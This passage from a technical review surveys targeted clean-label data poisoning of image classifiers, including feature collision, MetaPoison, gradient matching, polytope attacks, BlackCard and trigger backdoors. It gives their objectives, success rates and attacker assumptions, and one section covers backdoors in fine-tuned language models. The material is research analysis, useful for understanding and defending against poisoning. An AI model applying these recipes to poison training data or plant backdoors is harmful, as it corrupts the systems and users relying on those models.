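Later work in another setting supports the idea that some targets are much harder to attack than others. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, trying to make networks classify each one as each of the nine other classes. They used a different method, gradient matching, on networks trained from scratch, and poisoned 1% of the training data. The average success rate was 78.94%, but while 58.67% of the 900 combinations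 of picture and class succeeded in every trial, 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. Pictures that clean networks classified correctly throughout training were generally the hardest to attack. An average over random targets can therefore underestimate the success rate of an attacker who picks an easy target and overestimate that of one who needs a particular picture.

### A variant without the similarity coefficient

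β is hard to tune, because a value that suits one base image may leave visible traces on another or keep the poison too far from the target. *From Adversarial Examples to Data Poisoning Instances*, by Jing Lin, Kaiqi Xiong and Luley, adapts an existing method for making adversarial examples so that it produces a single poison for a transfer-learning model without a similarity coefficient.

Limiting how much each pixel can change is a natural step because feature collision resembles adversarial-example attacks, many of which already keep the altered picture close to the original. Some search for the smallest change that works, and others fix a maximum change in advance. The fast gradient sign method, for instance, moves every pixel value by the same fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The pixel-bounded version of feature collision also removes the need for β, although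 the attacker still has to choose the bound.

However, an ordinary adversarial example would not necessarily make a good poison. It only has to cross the decision boundary, so a dog image that a clean head labels as a fish can still be far from the attacker's target fish in feature space. Training on that image would correct the head's label for it but might not change the target's label. The bound s(t) ≥ m − ‖w‖δ applies to a poison made by any method, but it helps the attacker only if δ is small.

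### Larger datasets and newer extractors

Later experiments with feature collision often use many poisons. Xu and colleagues included it in their tests on a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They trained a linear head on 250 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and limited the attacker to 1% of the data, or about 25 images. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, uses 500 poisons for each attack on CIFAR-10. Success rates from such experiments cannot be compared with the 100% success rate from 2018, because several poisons around one target affect the head more strongly than one does.

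No one appears to have published a test of a single feature-collision poison on the feature extractors that many developers now prefer. These include vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches; CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions; and Meta's DINO models, which were trained on images without labels. The closest experiments differ in the attacker's goal, the number of poisons or when the attack takes place.

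*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) reports attacks on a classifier built on CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder. The attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy using 1,500 poisons, or 3% of the data. When the attacker could insert feature vectors directly into the training data, accuracy fell from 92.3% by 43 to 45 percentage points. When the attacker had to produce images with matching features, and the researchers removed anomalous ones, accuracy fell by only about 7 points. The attack may have weakened partly because no natural-looking image has the features the attacker wants. Feature collision has an advantage here because at least one real image, the target, is known to have the desired features. It is still an open question whether an altered image of a dog can reach the same point as the target in CLIP's feature space.

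Evidence about DINOv2 comes from attacks at test time. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) examines detectors that use frozen CLIP, Swin (a type of vision transformer) or DINOv2 features to identify AI-generated images. The attacker used the frozen network to calculate changes to test images. Against DINOv2, neither the paper's own method nor a standard one succeeded in more than 62% of cases, which the paper attributes to the stability of DINOv2's features. If small pixel changes move these features less, a poison would end up further from its target, and δ would be larger. But the 62% figure doesn't predict how often poisoning would succeed, because the tasks differ in two ways. Changing a detector's answer is easier than a collision because it doesn't require matching one particular image, but a poisoner benefits from a head that will be trained on the altered picture.

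The guarantee that the head can fit any single poison also depends on the number of features. A vision transformer of the common "base" size produces 768 features, fewer than half as many as Inception v3, so with a two-class head the guarantee ends at roughly 770 training images. The 2018 experiment used 1,801, more than twice that number.

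## What happens to one poisoned image when every layer is retrained

Feature collision works on a frozen extractor because training cannot change the match between the poison's features and the target's. End-to-end fine-tuning can change it, because the attacker computes the collision with the public weights and the victim then updates those weights on data that includes the poison. Shafahi and colleagues also tried a single poison against a network trained end to end, and the attack failed.

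### A poisoned frog and an airplane

The victim was a scaled-down AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It had already been trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and classified 74.5% of the test images correctly. Shafahi and colleagues chose an airplane as the target and a frog as the base, and ran the collision algorithm for 12,000 rounds. They then added the poison to the training set and trained every layer for ten more passes through the data.

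Plots of both images' features show that the poison lay on top of the target, among the airplanes, before this retraining, so the collision had worked. After retraining, the poison was back among the frogs while the target was still among the airplanes, because the network had learned to classify the poison as a frog without changing how it classified the target.

Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to changes in the network's early layers, whose filters respond to simple patterns such as edges. The poison exploits flaws in these filters, so that a faint pattern in a picture of a frog produces the features of an airplane. Training on the poison with the label "frog" corrects the flaws. In the bound s(t) ≥ m − ‖w‖δ, the poison's score m still ends up positive, but the distance δ between poison and target is now larger than the attacker measured.

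### Why matching the last layer is not enough

A short calculation shows where the extra freedom comes from. Let s(x) be the score for the base class and θ all the weights that the victim trains. One small training step on the poison p changes the score of the target t by approximately

Δs(t) ≈ η · g · (∇_θ s(t) · ∇_θ s(p))

Here η is the learning rate, and g is a positive number that grows with the poison's remaining loss. The product in brackets measures how much the two scores depend on the same weights in the same way.

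If the victim trains only the head, the gradient of a score is the image's list of features, with a 1 appended for the constant. The dot product of the target's and poison's gradients is then f(t) · f(p) + 1. When the features match, the target's score rises exactly as much as the poison's.

If the victim trains every layer, the product gains a term for each additional layer, which depends on that layer's input. The first layer's input is the pixels, which show a frog in one image and an airplane in the other. Even when the two images collide in the last layer, the terms for earlier layers need not be large or even positive. Training can therefore raise the poison's score through the early layers without raising the target's as much, and each such step also weakens the match in the last layer.

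The measured decision boundaries fit this account. One poison rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average when the features were frozen, while even 50 poisons rotated it by only fractions of a degree under end-to-end training. But the dog-or-fish heads, trained on frozen features, started from random weights and trained for 100 passes. AlexNet's head, trained end to end, started from trained weights and had ten passes at a learning rate more than 500 times lower, so it would probably have rotated very little anyway. The feature plots are better evidence because they show the poison moving in feature space.

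One poisoned image failed when every layer was retrained, but this result has been tested much less than the attack's success on frozen features. The plots show a single pair of images, and the poison was one of 50,000 training images, compared with one of 1,801 in the frozen-feature test. The victim model also kept training on a dataset it had already learned, whereas in ordinary transfer learning the dataset and the head are both new. A single poison would have more influence on training in a small new dataset, and it is unclear how often the early layers would still correct it.

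### Fifty frogs with a faint airplane in each

To keep the poison and the target together, Shafahi and colleagues blended the target into each base image before running the collision algorithm:

b_new = γt + (1 − γ)b

With an opacity γ of 0.3, blending a frog pixel of 80 with an airplane pixel of 200 gives 116. The frog pixel changes by 36 units, compared with a limit of 2 units in the pixel-bounded attack on frozen features. The poison contains some of the target's shapes and colours, which the early layers cannot filter out as easily as a faint artificial pattern.

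They also used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image. To resist the attack, the network has to learn features that separate the target from all of these images. When it fails, training pulls the target along with the poisons towards the base class and across the boundary, which barely moves.

With 50 poisons, or 0.1% of the training set, the attack made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. The success rate rose as the number of poisons increased from 1 to 70, and fell when the opacity was lowered to 20%. When the poisons were frogs and the targets were airplanes, 50 poisons succeeded 53% of the time against randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the time against outliers, the 50 airplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence. This 17-point gap is consistent with the paper's advice to target outliers, but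 the groups are small enough that chance could explain it.

Shafahi and colleagues then left out one ingredient at a time. The attack failed when all 50 poisons came from the same frog, probably because a single change to the filters could then correct for all of them. It also failed when they skipped the collision algorithm, and when they did not blend the target into the poisons. They tested only one target, an airplane that the clean network gave about a 70% probability of being an airplane, so the results do not show how much each ingredient contributes on average. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) also report in *MetaPoison* that feature collision without blending failed in their comparison.

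### Whether a blended image is still clean-label

Shafahi and colleagues argue that an honest labeller would still give a blended image its existing label. On CIFAR-10's tiny pictures, a 30% overlay is often hard to recognise, and a labeller who does not know the target has no reason to look for it. This is their judgement, not the result of a trial with labellers, and they acknowledge that the frog images overlaid with airplanes look less clean than the dog images overlaid with birds. At 50% opacity the overlay is noticeable.

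Later papers use a stricter standard for what counts as clean-label. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) puts blending in a separate category from clean-label attacks and considers it easy to detect. Huang and Goldstein co-wrote both that paper and the 2018 one. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) notes that even the ordinary collision objective does not guarantee a clean-label poison, because its penalty on pixel changes is soft, and prefers a hard limit on every pixel.

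The blended frogs are probably clean-label in the literal sense, since a person who had to choose among ten classes would still choose "frog". But the blending is noticeable, and a ghostly airplane would be much easier to see in a large photograph. For such photographs, Shafahi and colleagues suggest hiding the target in plain sight, for instance by adding the airplane to the sky behind the frog. The label would still be correct, but they report no experiment testing the idea.

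### MetaPoison: looking ahead through training

Huang and colleagues gave up the collision altogether. What the attacker really wants is a set of poisons that leaves the trained network with a low loss on the target under the wrong label. Finding it exactly would mean differentiating through the victim's whole training run, which is infeasible for a deep network. MetaPoison simulates only the next two training steps:

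θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L_train(θ₀)
θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L_train(θ₁)

The training loss L_train includes the poisons, so θ₂ depends on their pixels. The attacker backpropagates through both training steps to find how each pixel affects the target's loss at θ₂, changes the pixels to reduce that loss, and repeats this 60 times.

The attacker does not know the victim's random starting weights or the order of its training images. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged over 24 substitute networks, each at a different stage of training, and restarted each one from new random weights when it finished. Poisons made on a single network fitted that network's current weights too closely and did not work on others.

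MetaPoison recreated the 2018 conditions for fine-tuning and gave the attacker the victim's pretrained weights. Its attack reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images, without blending and without changing any colour value by more than 8 units. In one successful attack with five poisons, the poisons' features were far from the target's before fine-tuning, yet the target still crossed the boundary afterwards. So an attack on end-to-end fine-tuning does not need a feature collision, as long as training on the poisons moves the target across the boundary.

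Attacking networks trained from scratch took far more poisoned images. With 500 poisons, or 1% of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes, while feature collision never succeeded in the same setting. Huang and colleagues mention that even one altered dog image occasionally changed a ResNet20's prediction, but they give no separate success rate. Unpoisoned networks also mistake some birds for dogs, so a few such successes are weak evidence that the poisoned image caused them.

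### Gradient matching

MetaPoison requires a lot of computation, mainly because it uses many substitute networks. Geiping and colleagues found a way to anticipate training with less computation. Xu and colleagues later used this method in their attacks on CIFAR-10 planes.

Suppose the attacker could add the target to the training set with the wrong label. Each time the victim trained on it, the weights would move along a particular gradient. Gradient matching alters the poisons so that their combined gradient, computed with their correct labels, points in the same direction. The attacker minimises

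1 − cos(∇_θ L(t, wrong label), Σ ∇_θ L(pᵢ, correct label))

where the sum runs over all the poisons and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The expression is zero when the directions agree. The gradients cover the weights of every layer, so this objective includes the terms that a collision in the last layer leaves out.

The attacker needs only one trained network and keeps its weights fixed while altering the images. The method also includes random crops and flips, because data augmentation would otherwise weaken the poisons. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough, every step reduces the target's loss under the wrong label. The attacker enforces the alignment at only one setting of the weights, so the theorem does not guarantee success. But when Geiping and colleagues tracked the alignment during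 training, its average stayed positive in a poisoned ResNet-18 and turned negative in a clean one.

On CIFAR-10, 500 poisons made with gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Feature collision, with the same number of poisons and the same limit of 16 units per colour value, succeeded in 1.25%. Against a six-layer network, feature collision succeeded in 52.5% of trials and gradient matching in 86.25%. This is consistent with the idea that each additional layer gives training another way to separate the poison from the target, although the attacker could also make changes twice as large on the six-layer network.

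Gradient matching also worked on ImageNet. Geiping and colleagues altered 0.05% of the training set, about 650 photographs, and compromised a newly trained ResNet-18 in 80% of trials. An outsider would have to get hundreds of pictures past the victim rather than one.

### A checkerboard trigger in fine-tuned networks

MetaPoison and gradient matching, both from 2020, were tested on small or older networks. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned every layer of three networks pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-S (a more recent convolutional design) and Swin-T (a small vision transformer). Their trigger backdoor attack makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker, in a chessboard pattern, in some training images of one class and leaves the labels unchanged. At test time, the attacker adds the same pattern to any image they want the network to assign to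 that class.

The dataset had 129,395 photographs in 100 ImageNet classes. Yang and colleagues poisoned 520 of them, which is 0.4% of the dataset and 40% of the 1,300 images in the chosen class. With a pattern strength of 16 units, ConvNeXt-S assigned this class to 84.51% of the triggered test images, ResNet-50 to 82.13% and Swin-T to 79.21%. Raising the strength to 24 units at test time brought all three figures above 91%. The networks still classified 81% to 83% of clean images correctly.

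Retraining every layer therefore does not protect against all poisoning attacks, even on current architectures. But these results do not show that one poisoned image is enough, because the attacks required hundreds of them and a change to every test image that the attacker wanted misclassified. Even reducing the number of poisoned images from 520 to 460 lowered the success rate from 83.76% to 59.23% for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the same data. The experiment also did not test transfer to an unfamiliar task, because the networks' original training data included the 100 classes.

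A trigger has an advantage over a target image because the same pattern appears in both the poisons and the test images, so whatever the early layers learn about it during training also helps the attacker at test time. Yang and colleagues chose a checkerboard because neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so a rapidly alternating pattern stands out. The 2017 influence attack similarly exploited directions in which the training data vary little.

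With small images, this advantage can be large enough for one poison to work. On CIFAR-10, a single training image with a 10-unit checkerboard caused a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to classify 74.41% of triggered test images as the attacker's class. One altered image can therefore plant a backdoor even when every layer is trained, if the attacker can also alter the test images. None of the fine-tuning experiments used only one poison.

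### Low-rank adapters, between frozen and fully trained

LoRA trains small modules that can change the features only in a restricted way. Each module adds the product of two narrow matrices, BA, to a layer's weight matrix W. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, full fine-tuning adjusts 589,824 weights. With a rank of 8, meaning that A has eight rows and B has eight columns, LoRA adjusts 12,288, or about 2% as many.

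No one seems to have published a test of a single clean-label poison against an image classifier adapted with LoRA. The most relevant evidence comes from attacks at test time. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) used the public weights of DINOv2 to alter images so that their features were as far as possible from those of the originals. A classifier on the unmodified network got 0.2% of the altered images right. Accuracy was still only 10.4% after LoRA fine-tuning at rank 8, but it was 92.4% after full fine-tuning. Two other pretrained networks showed the same pattern.

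These results suggest that a shift in features calculated on the public network often survives LoRA and rarely survives full fine-tuning. A collision might also survive LoRA, which would make LoRA closer to a frozen extractor for the attacker. But a collision has to match one particular point in feature space, so a smaller disturbance could break it. The victim models of Pulfer and colleagues also never trained on the altered images, whereas a victim of poisoning does, and that training returned the frog to its class in 2018. LoRA's low rank may not prevent such a correction, since separating one poison from one target requires moving their features apart along only a single direction.

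Experiments on language models suggest a different trade-off, though they involve triggers and many poisoned examples rather than one poisoned image. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on BERT-large, a text classifier. LoRA resisted trigger backdoors better, by up to 30%, but handled randomly flipped labels worse. Raising LoRA's rank reduced its resistance to backdoors. *SCOUT* (2025) also reports higher backdoor success under full fine-tuning than under LoRA.

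The opposite holds when the backdoor is already in the downloaded weights. In the language models tested in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), such backdoors typically still worked almost 100% of the time after LoRA training. For images, Jin and colleagues cite an older attack whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% once the victim fine-tuned all the layers. A network that changes less during training appears to learn less from poisoned data but also to keep more of what it had already learned. For a single colliding image, the first effect hinders the attack and the second helps it, because the attack depends on the head learning the poison's label while the features underneath stay as they were.

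## Attacks on networks and photographs the attacker has not seen

The single-poison attacks on frozen features require a copy of the victim's feature extractor and the exact image file that the classifier will later misclassify. An attacker may not have these. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers developed attacks that do without one or both, though nearly all of them use several poisons.

### Why a collision in one network may not be a collision in another

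The faint pattern in a feature-collision poison works because the weights of a particular extractor amplify it. A network with different random starting weights, or a different arrangement of layers, amplifies different patterns, so a picture of a dog altered to match a fish may still have the features of an ordinary dog in that network. In that case, the distance δ between poison and target is about as large as between any dog and any fish, and the poison is harmless because the victim's head can label it "dog" without moving its boundary.

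In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) point out a further difficulty for the poisoner, who has to make the image before the classifier's boundary exists. Someone who alters a test image is attacking a finished classifier, whose boundary is fixed and which they can often query. But networks trained on similar data share some weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues cite research by Tramèr and colleagues, which found that the same small changes to an image can fool several networks trained on one dataset.

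An attacker can exploit this by using several substitute networks. The simplest method is to make poisons that collide with the target in all of them at once, by minimising

Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖fᵢ(pⱼ) − fᵢ(t)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

where fᵢ gives the features from network i and pⱼ is poison j. The division keeps a network with large feature values from dominating the sum.

Each added network makes the task harder. Eighteen networks with 500 features each would impose 9,000 conditions on every poison, but a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 colour values to adjust. The most dependable way to meet so many conditions is to make the poison look like the target. When Zhu and colleagues altered photographs of hooks to bring their network features close to those of a fish photograph, a fish's tail became visible in one of them and almost a whole fish in another.

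### Surrounding the target instead of matching it

Zhu and colleagues proposed Convex Polytope, an attack that spreads several poisons around the target in feature space, so that the target lies inside the polytope (a flat-sided shape) whose corners are the poisons. The attack does not require any poison to match the target.

The attack rests on a proposition about linear classifiers. Every linear classifier that gives all the poisons a certain label also gives the target that label if, and only if, the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features:

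f(t) = a₁f(p₁) + a₂f(p₂) + … + aₖf(pₖ)

Here k is the number of poisons, no weight aⱼ is negative, and the weights add up to 1.

The "if" part holds because the head's score is linear. If the equation above holds, the target's score is the same weighted average of the poisons' scores, s(t) = a₁s(p₁) + … + aₖs(pₖ). The head's constant is unchanged because the weights add up to 1. An average of positive numbers is positive, so a head that labels every poison "dog" also labels the target "dog". With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the score for "dog" and the score for each other class.

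For the "only if" part, suppose the target lies outside the polytope, and let u be the point of the polytope closest to it. Draw a flat boundary halfway between the target and u, perpendicular to the line joining them. Every poison lies on u's side, because if one lay on the target's side, moving a short way from u towards that poison would reach a point in the polytope closer to the target than u. A classifier with this boundary labels all the poisons "dog" and the target "fish", so there is no guarantee for a target outside the polytope.

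With only one poison, the single weight has to be 1, and the condition becomes f(t) = f(p), an exact collision.

Suppose two poisons lie in a plane at (0, 0) and (4, 0), with the target at (1, 0). The target is three quarters of the first poison plus one quarter of the second. If a linear head gives the poisons scores of 2 and 6, the target's score must be 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3, even though neither poison matches the target. Without the second poison, the head could classify the target differently from the remaining poison, because a vertical boundary at x = 0.5 separates them. The head could also classify the target differently from both poisons if the target moved up to (1, 1), because a horizontal boundary at y = 0.5 would separate it from them.

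A near miss can still succeed. If the target lies a distance ρ from the polytope, the earlier bound for one poison carries over, with the nearest weighted average in place of the poison:

s(t) ≥ a₁s(p₁) + … + aₖs(pₖ) − ‖w‖ρ

Zhu and colleagues argue that this is why the polytope works better when the extractor is unknown. In the plane, the points within one unit of a single poison fill a disc with an area of about 3.1. The points within one unit of the line between the two poisons fill an area of about 11.1, and the attack can succeed with a target anywhere in this larger region. Near misses are also normal in practice. Five poisons span at most four of the feature space's hundreds of dimensions, so the target is extremely unlikely to fall exactly among them in a network the attacker has never used.

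### Five poisoned ships and eighteen substitutes

To make the poisons, the attacker minimises the distance between the target and a weighted average of the poisons, summed over all the substitute networks. The weights can differ between networks. In each round, the attacker finds the best weights for each network while keeping the images fixed, then takes one gradient step on the images through all the networks, and finally clips every colour value to its permitted range. Zhu and colleagues ran up to 4,000 rounds per target.

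They also used dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's neurons in each round. This makes one stored network behave like many slightly different ones without using extra memory, so the poisons depend less on any particular set of weights.

For the main test, Zhu and colleagues trained networks on 48,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, froze everything except the head, and trained the head on 500 other pictures, 50 from each class. They altered five of the 50 ships so that the victim would label one chosen frog as a ship, and repeated this for 50 different frogs. The 18 substitutes came from six architectures, each trained at three dropout rates. Six of the eight victim networks shared an architecture with the substitutes but had different weights. The other two, a ResNet18 and a DenseNet121, had architectures the attacker had not used.

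Feature collision, also with five poisons and all 18 substitutes, succeeded for at most half of the targets against each of the eight victims. Convex Polytope succeeded for near or above 50% of the targets in most cases. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed.

Several conditions favoured the attacker. The substitutes had been trained on the same 48,000 images as the victim's extractor, and the victim trained its head until it overfitted the 500 images. Five poisons made up only 1% of this small dataset but 10% of its ship images. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 units out of 255, whereas Shafahi and colleagues had allowed only 2 units.

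Poisons designed for the last layer almost never worked when the victim fine-tuned every layer. The proposition still applies to the head of a fine-tuned network, but *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) explains that the poisons' features have to surround the target's after training, not just before it. Zhu and colleagues therefore built polytopes at several depths of the substitute networks. This raised the success rate above 60% for every victim that shared an architecture with a substitute. The success rate remained very low against GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the substitutes' designs in this test.

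### Putting the target in the middle

Convex Polytope has no reason to move the target any deeper once it is inside the polytope, because the distance it minimises is already zero. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, observed that the target therefore tends to end up close to the polytope's surface, where a small difference between the substitutes and the victim's network can put it outside. Their attack fixes every weight at 1/k and minimises

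Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

which pulls the average position of the poisons onto the target.

In the example with two poisons, the target would now be at (2, 0). If the victim's network shifts it 1.5 units to the left relative to the poisons, it is still between them, at 0.5, whereas a target that started at (1, 0) would be outside, at −0.5. Equal weights probably also reduce the effect of errors in the poisons' positions. If each of five poisons lands slightly off its intended position, and the errors are independent and similar in size, their equal average is off by about 45% of a typical single error. With one weight of 0.6 and four of 0.1, the weighted average is off by about 63%.

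Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine sets of unequal fixed weights to check whether the improvement came from centring the target or just from fixing the weights in advance. The attack generally did better with more even weights, especially against unfamiliar architectures. They also argue theoretically that, because the order of the training images should not matter, the trained classifier depends on the poisons only through an average of some set of features. They acknowledge that the theorem behind this argument does not establish that these are the extractor's features, so the experiment with unequal weights is the stronger evidence.

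In the test with ships and frogs, a version of Bullseye Polytope that averages three random dropout draws per round beat Convex Polytope by an average of 7.44 percentage points on frozen features and 26.75 points under end-to-end fine-tuning. Bullseye Polytope was also much faster, because it skips the search for weights that takes up most of Convex Polytope's computing time. Making five poisons took 88 minutes instead of 1,002 on frozen features, and 98 instead of 1,180 for fine-tuning. On a newer graphics card, Xu and colleagues needed 100 seconds per attack for Bullseye Polytope and over an hour for Convex Polytope, so they left Convex Polytope out of their study.

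On frozen features, after 800 rounds, the success rate rose from 28% with three poisons to 42.5% with five, 49.5% with seven and 57.75% with ten. Extra poisons generally did not bring the average closer to the target. According to Aghakhani and colleagues, most failures happened because some clean frogs in the training set lay close to the target in the victim's feature space, and additional poisons helped by outnumbering them. These frogs also affected how the victims' heads classified the poisons. With five poisons, the heads labelled only 84.45% of them as ships. The proposition assumes a head that gives every poison the intended label, so it did not apply in many trials.

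Three was the smallest number of poisons tested. With one poison, the average is the poison itself, and the method reduces to feature collision on several networks. Based on the trend, a single poison would probably have succeeded less than 28% of the time.

Success also depended on how much the attacker was allowed to change the images. Aghakhani and colleagues found noticeable noise in their poisons at the usual limit of 0.1. With five poisons, lowering the limit to 0.03 (about 8 units out of 255) reduced success from 42.5% to 33%, and lowering it to 0.01 (2.5 units) reduced it to 4.5%. In 2018, a single poison succeeded every time under a limit close to 0.01, but that attacker had the victim's extractor and used larger photographs, with many more pixels to adjust than a CIFAR-10 picture.

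The average success rate over all 90 combinations of original and intended class was 40.83%, slightly lower than the 47.25% for frogs labelled as ships. Attacks that aimed for "airplane" or "deer" succeeded much less often.

Keeping the extractor's training data private hinders these attacks more than keeping its architecture secret. When the substitutes and the victim's extractor had no training images in common, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time, even though all the images came from CIFAR-10. An extractor trained on a company's own photographs would probably differ more from any substitute. Xu and colleagues, citing a 2021 benchmark, describe attacks as severely weakened when attackers have to rely on substitutes.

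### BlackCard and its near-perfect single poison

A third method appears to contradict this pattern. *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Guo and Liu, 2020) describes BlackCard, which requires the attacker to know only the victim's task and list of labels. With one poisoned image, it succeeded at least 98% of the time on five of six image-recognition tasks.

The attacker starts with a pretrained model for the same task and trains it on a mislabelled copy of the target, until it confidently gives the target the base class's label. This creates a second model, the attacking model. The attacker then makes the poison by minimising

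‖x − b‖² + α(|g(x) − 1|² − ‖f(x) − f(b)‖² + ‖f(x) − f(t)‖²)

where g(x) is the probability of the base class according to the attacking model, f(x) gives the features from the original pretrained model, and α balances the pixel term against the rest. The first and last terms are those of feature collision. The other two make the attacking model confident that the poison belongs to the base class while moving its features away from those of the base image. The idea is that the poison's label should then depend on the features it shares with the target. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, accordingly treats BlackCard as feature collision with an extended objective.

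Guo and Liu tested the attack both with one poison and with several:

| Task | Success rate with one poison | Poisons needed for 100% confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% | 4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.8% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 10.4% | 6 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98% | 14 |
| VGG-Face (faces) | 100% | 3 |
| CASIA (faces) | 100% | 7 |

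The target in these tests was a plain black card, which belongs to none of the classes. This probably made the attack much easier. The polytope attacks mostly failed because clean images of the target's own class lay near the target, and a black card has no class of its own. Guo and Liu show successful examples with other targets, including a red card and a speed-limit sign, but give success rates only for the black card.

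The choice of target also affects how to interpret the CIFAR-10 result. A classifier with ten classes has to put the card in one of them, and Guo and Liu aimed for each class in turn, so one of the ten attempts would have counted as a success without any poison. The 10.4% success rate therefore suggests that a single poison had almost no effect on CIFAR-10, the dataset in which Zhu and colleagues tested real photographs as targets.

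BlackCard also depends on how good the attacker's model is compared with the victim's. Guo and Liu recommend a model that performs no better than the victim's, so that the victim's network can detect the features hidden in the poison. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with several poisons and a victim model that had an accuracy of 74.38%. The victim's confidence in the wrong label was 99.21% when the attacker's model had an accuracy of 81.29%, but only 3.3% when it had an accuracy of 82.14%. Such a large drop from a small change in accuracy suggests that accuracy is a poor guide to whether two models have compatible features. The paper's informal explanation of why the method works assumes that a network at least as good as the attacker's will extract the same relevant features from the poison, which is uncertain when the extractor is unknown.

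### Targets that change from one photograph to the next

An attacker who wants a camera to misidentify a particular car cannot know in advance exactly what picture the camera will take. Koh and Liang attacked 30 photographs of one dog but did not test whether the effect would extend to new photographs of it.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested their attack on photographs that the attacker had not used. They used the Multi-View Car dataset, which has photographs of 20 cars on a rotating platform, taken every 3 to 4 degrees. The attacker averaged the features of a few evenly spaced views of one car and placed the poisons around this average instead of around a single picture. The attacker wanted the networks to classify the car as a frog. "Ship" would have been too easy, because the networks already mistook some cars for ships. The test covered the 14 cars that the networks classified correctly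 more than 90% of the time.

With a frozen extractor and five target photographs, the poisoned classifiers labelled 49.56% of the unseen photographs as frogs. This was over 16 points higher than with one target photograph, though both attacks used five poisons. Under end-to-end fine-tuning, the improvement was 12 points. But the unseen views came from the same rotation as the known ones, so the car's surroundings and lighting varied much less than they would on a road.

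Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, used the same cars in a larger study of networks trained from scratch. They began with gradient matching, the method of Geiping and colleagues, and gave the attacker a single view of a car. The poisons worked well only on views from similar angles. Flipping and cropping the known photographs to imitate variety made the attack less successful.

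Their explanation concerns the strength of the poisons' effect on training. Gradient matching aligns only the direction of the poisons' gradient and ignores its length. Correctly labelled images usually have small gradients, because the network already classifies them well. Chen and colleagues therefore minimised a product of two quantities:

‖gₚ − gₜ‖² × (1 − cos(gₚ, gₜ))

Here gₚ is the average gradient of the poisons, and gₜ is the average gradient of the known target photographs under the wrong label. The first factor is small only when the two gradients agree in both length and direction. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if two sets of poisons match the target gradient's direction equally well, the set with the longer gradient reduces the loss more in one training step. This applies to the loss on any picture whose gradient is close enough to the target's, which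 should often include unseen views of the same car.

The attacker received 10 of about 100 photographs of each car. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, changing each colour value by up to 16 units. On the remaining photographs, the attack succeeded 76.48% to 90.13% of the time, depending on the network, compared with at most 1.11% without poisoning. The attack succeeded 56.16% of the time on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 0.5% of the images poisoned and a limit of 8 units.

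Across the four CIFAR-10 networks, this beat ordinary gradient matching by an average of 19.49 percentage points. More than half of that gain came from one small convolutional network, where the success rate rose from 30.38% to 76.48%. The average gain on the other three was about 11 points.

Chen and colleagues also photographed five objects (a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard) from different viewpoints in two scenes with different backgrounds and lighting. When the attacker had 20 photographs of each object, the attack succeeded on 54.92% of the remaining photographs. This is better evidence about everyday conditions than the car results, but it does not show how well the attack would work in a new scene, because the attacker had already seen each object in both scenes.

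The study also tested unknown networks and unseen photographs together, and the success rate depended heavily on the choice of substitute. Poisons made on a VGG11, an older and simpler design, succeeded 80.17% of the time against a ResNet-18 and 61.09% against LeViT-384, which includes transformer-style attention layers. Poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded only 17.18% of the time against VGG11 and 10.10% against LeViT-384. An attacker who cannot test the poisons on the victim's network cannot be sure which substitute will work well.

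A wrong guess about the training procedure can hurt the attack just as much. When the attacker assumed that the victim would randomly flip and crop its training images and the victim did not, the success rate on ResNet-18 fell from 90.13% to 33.57%. Making the poisons without random flips and crops was safer, with a success rate of 62.88% if the victim flipped and cropped its images and 79.42% if it did not.

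Chen and colleagues found that the attack remained fairly effective when they reduced the poisons to 0.2% of CIFAR-10. That is still 100 images, compared with the five that Aghakhani and colleagues used against a frozen extractor.

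## The 2021 benchmark that retested the attacks under ordinary training

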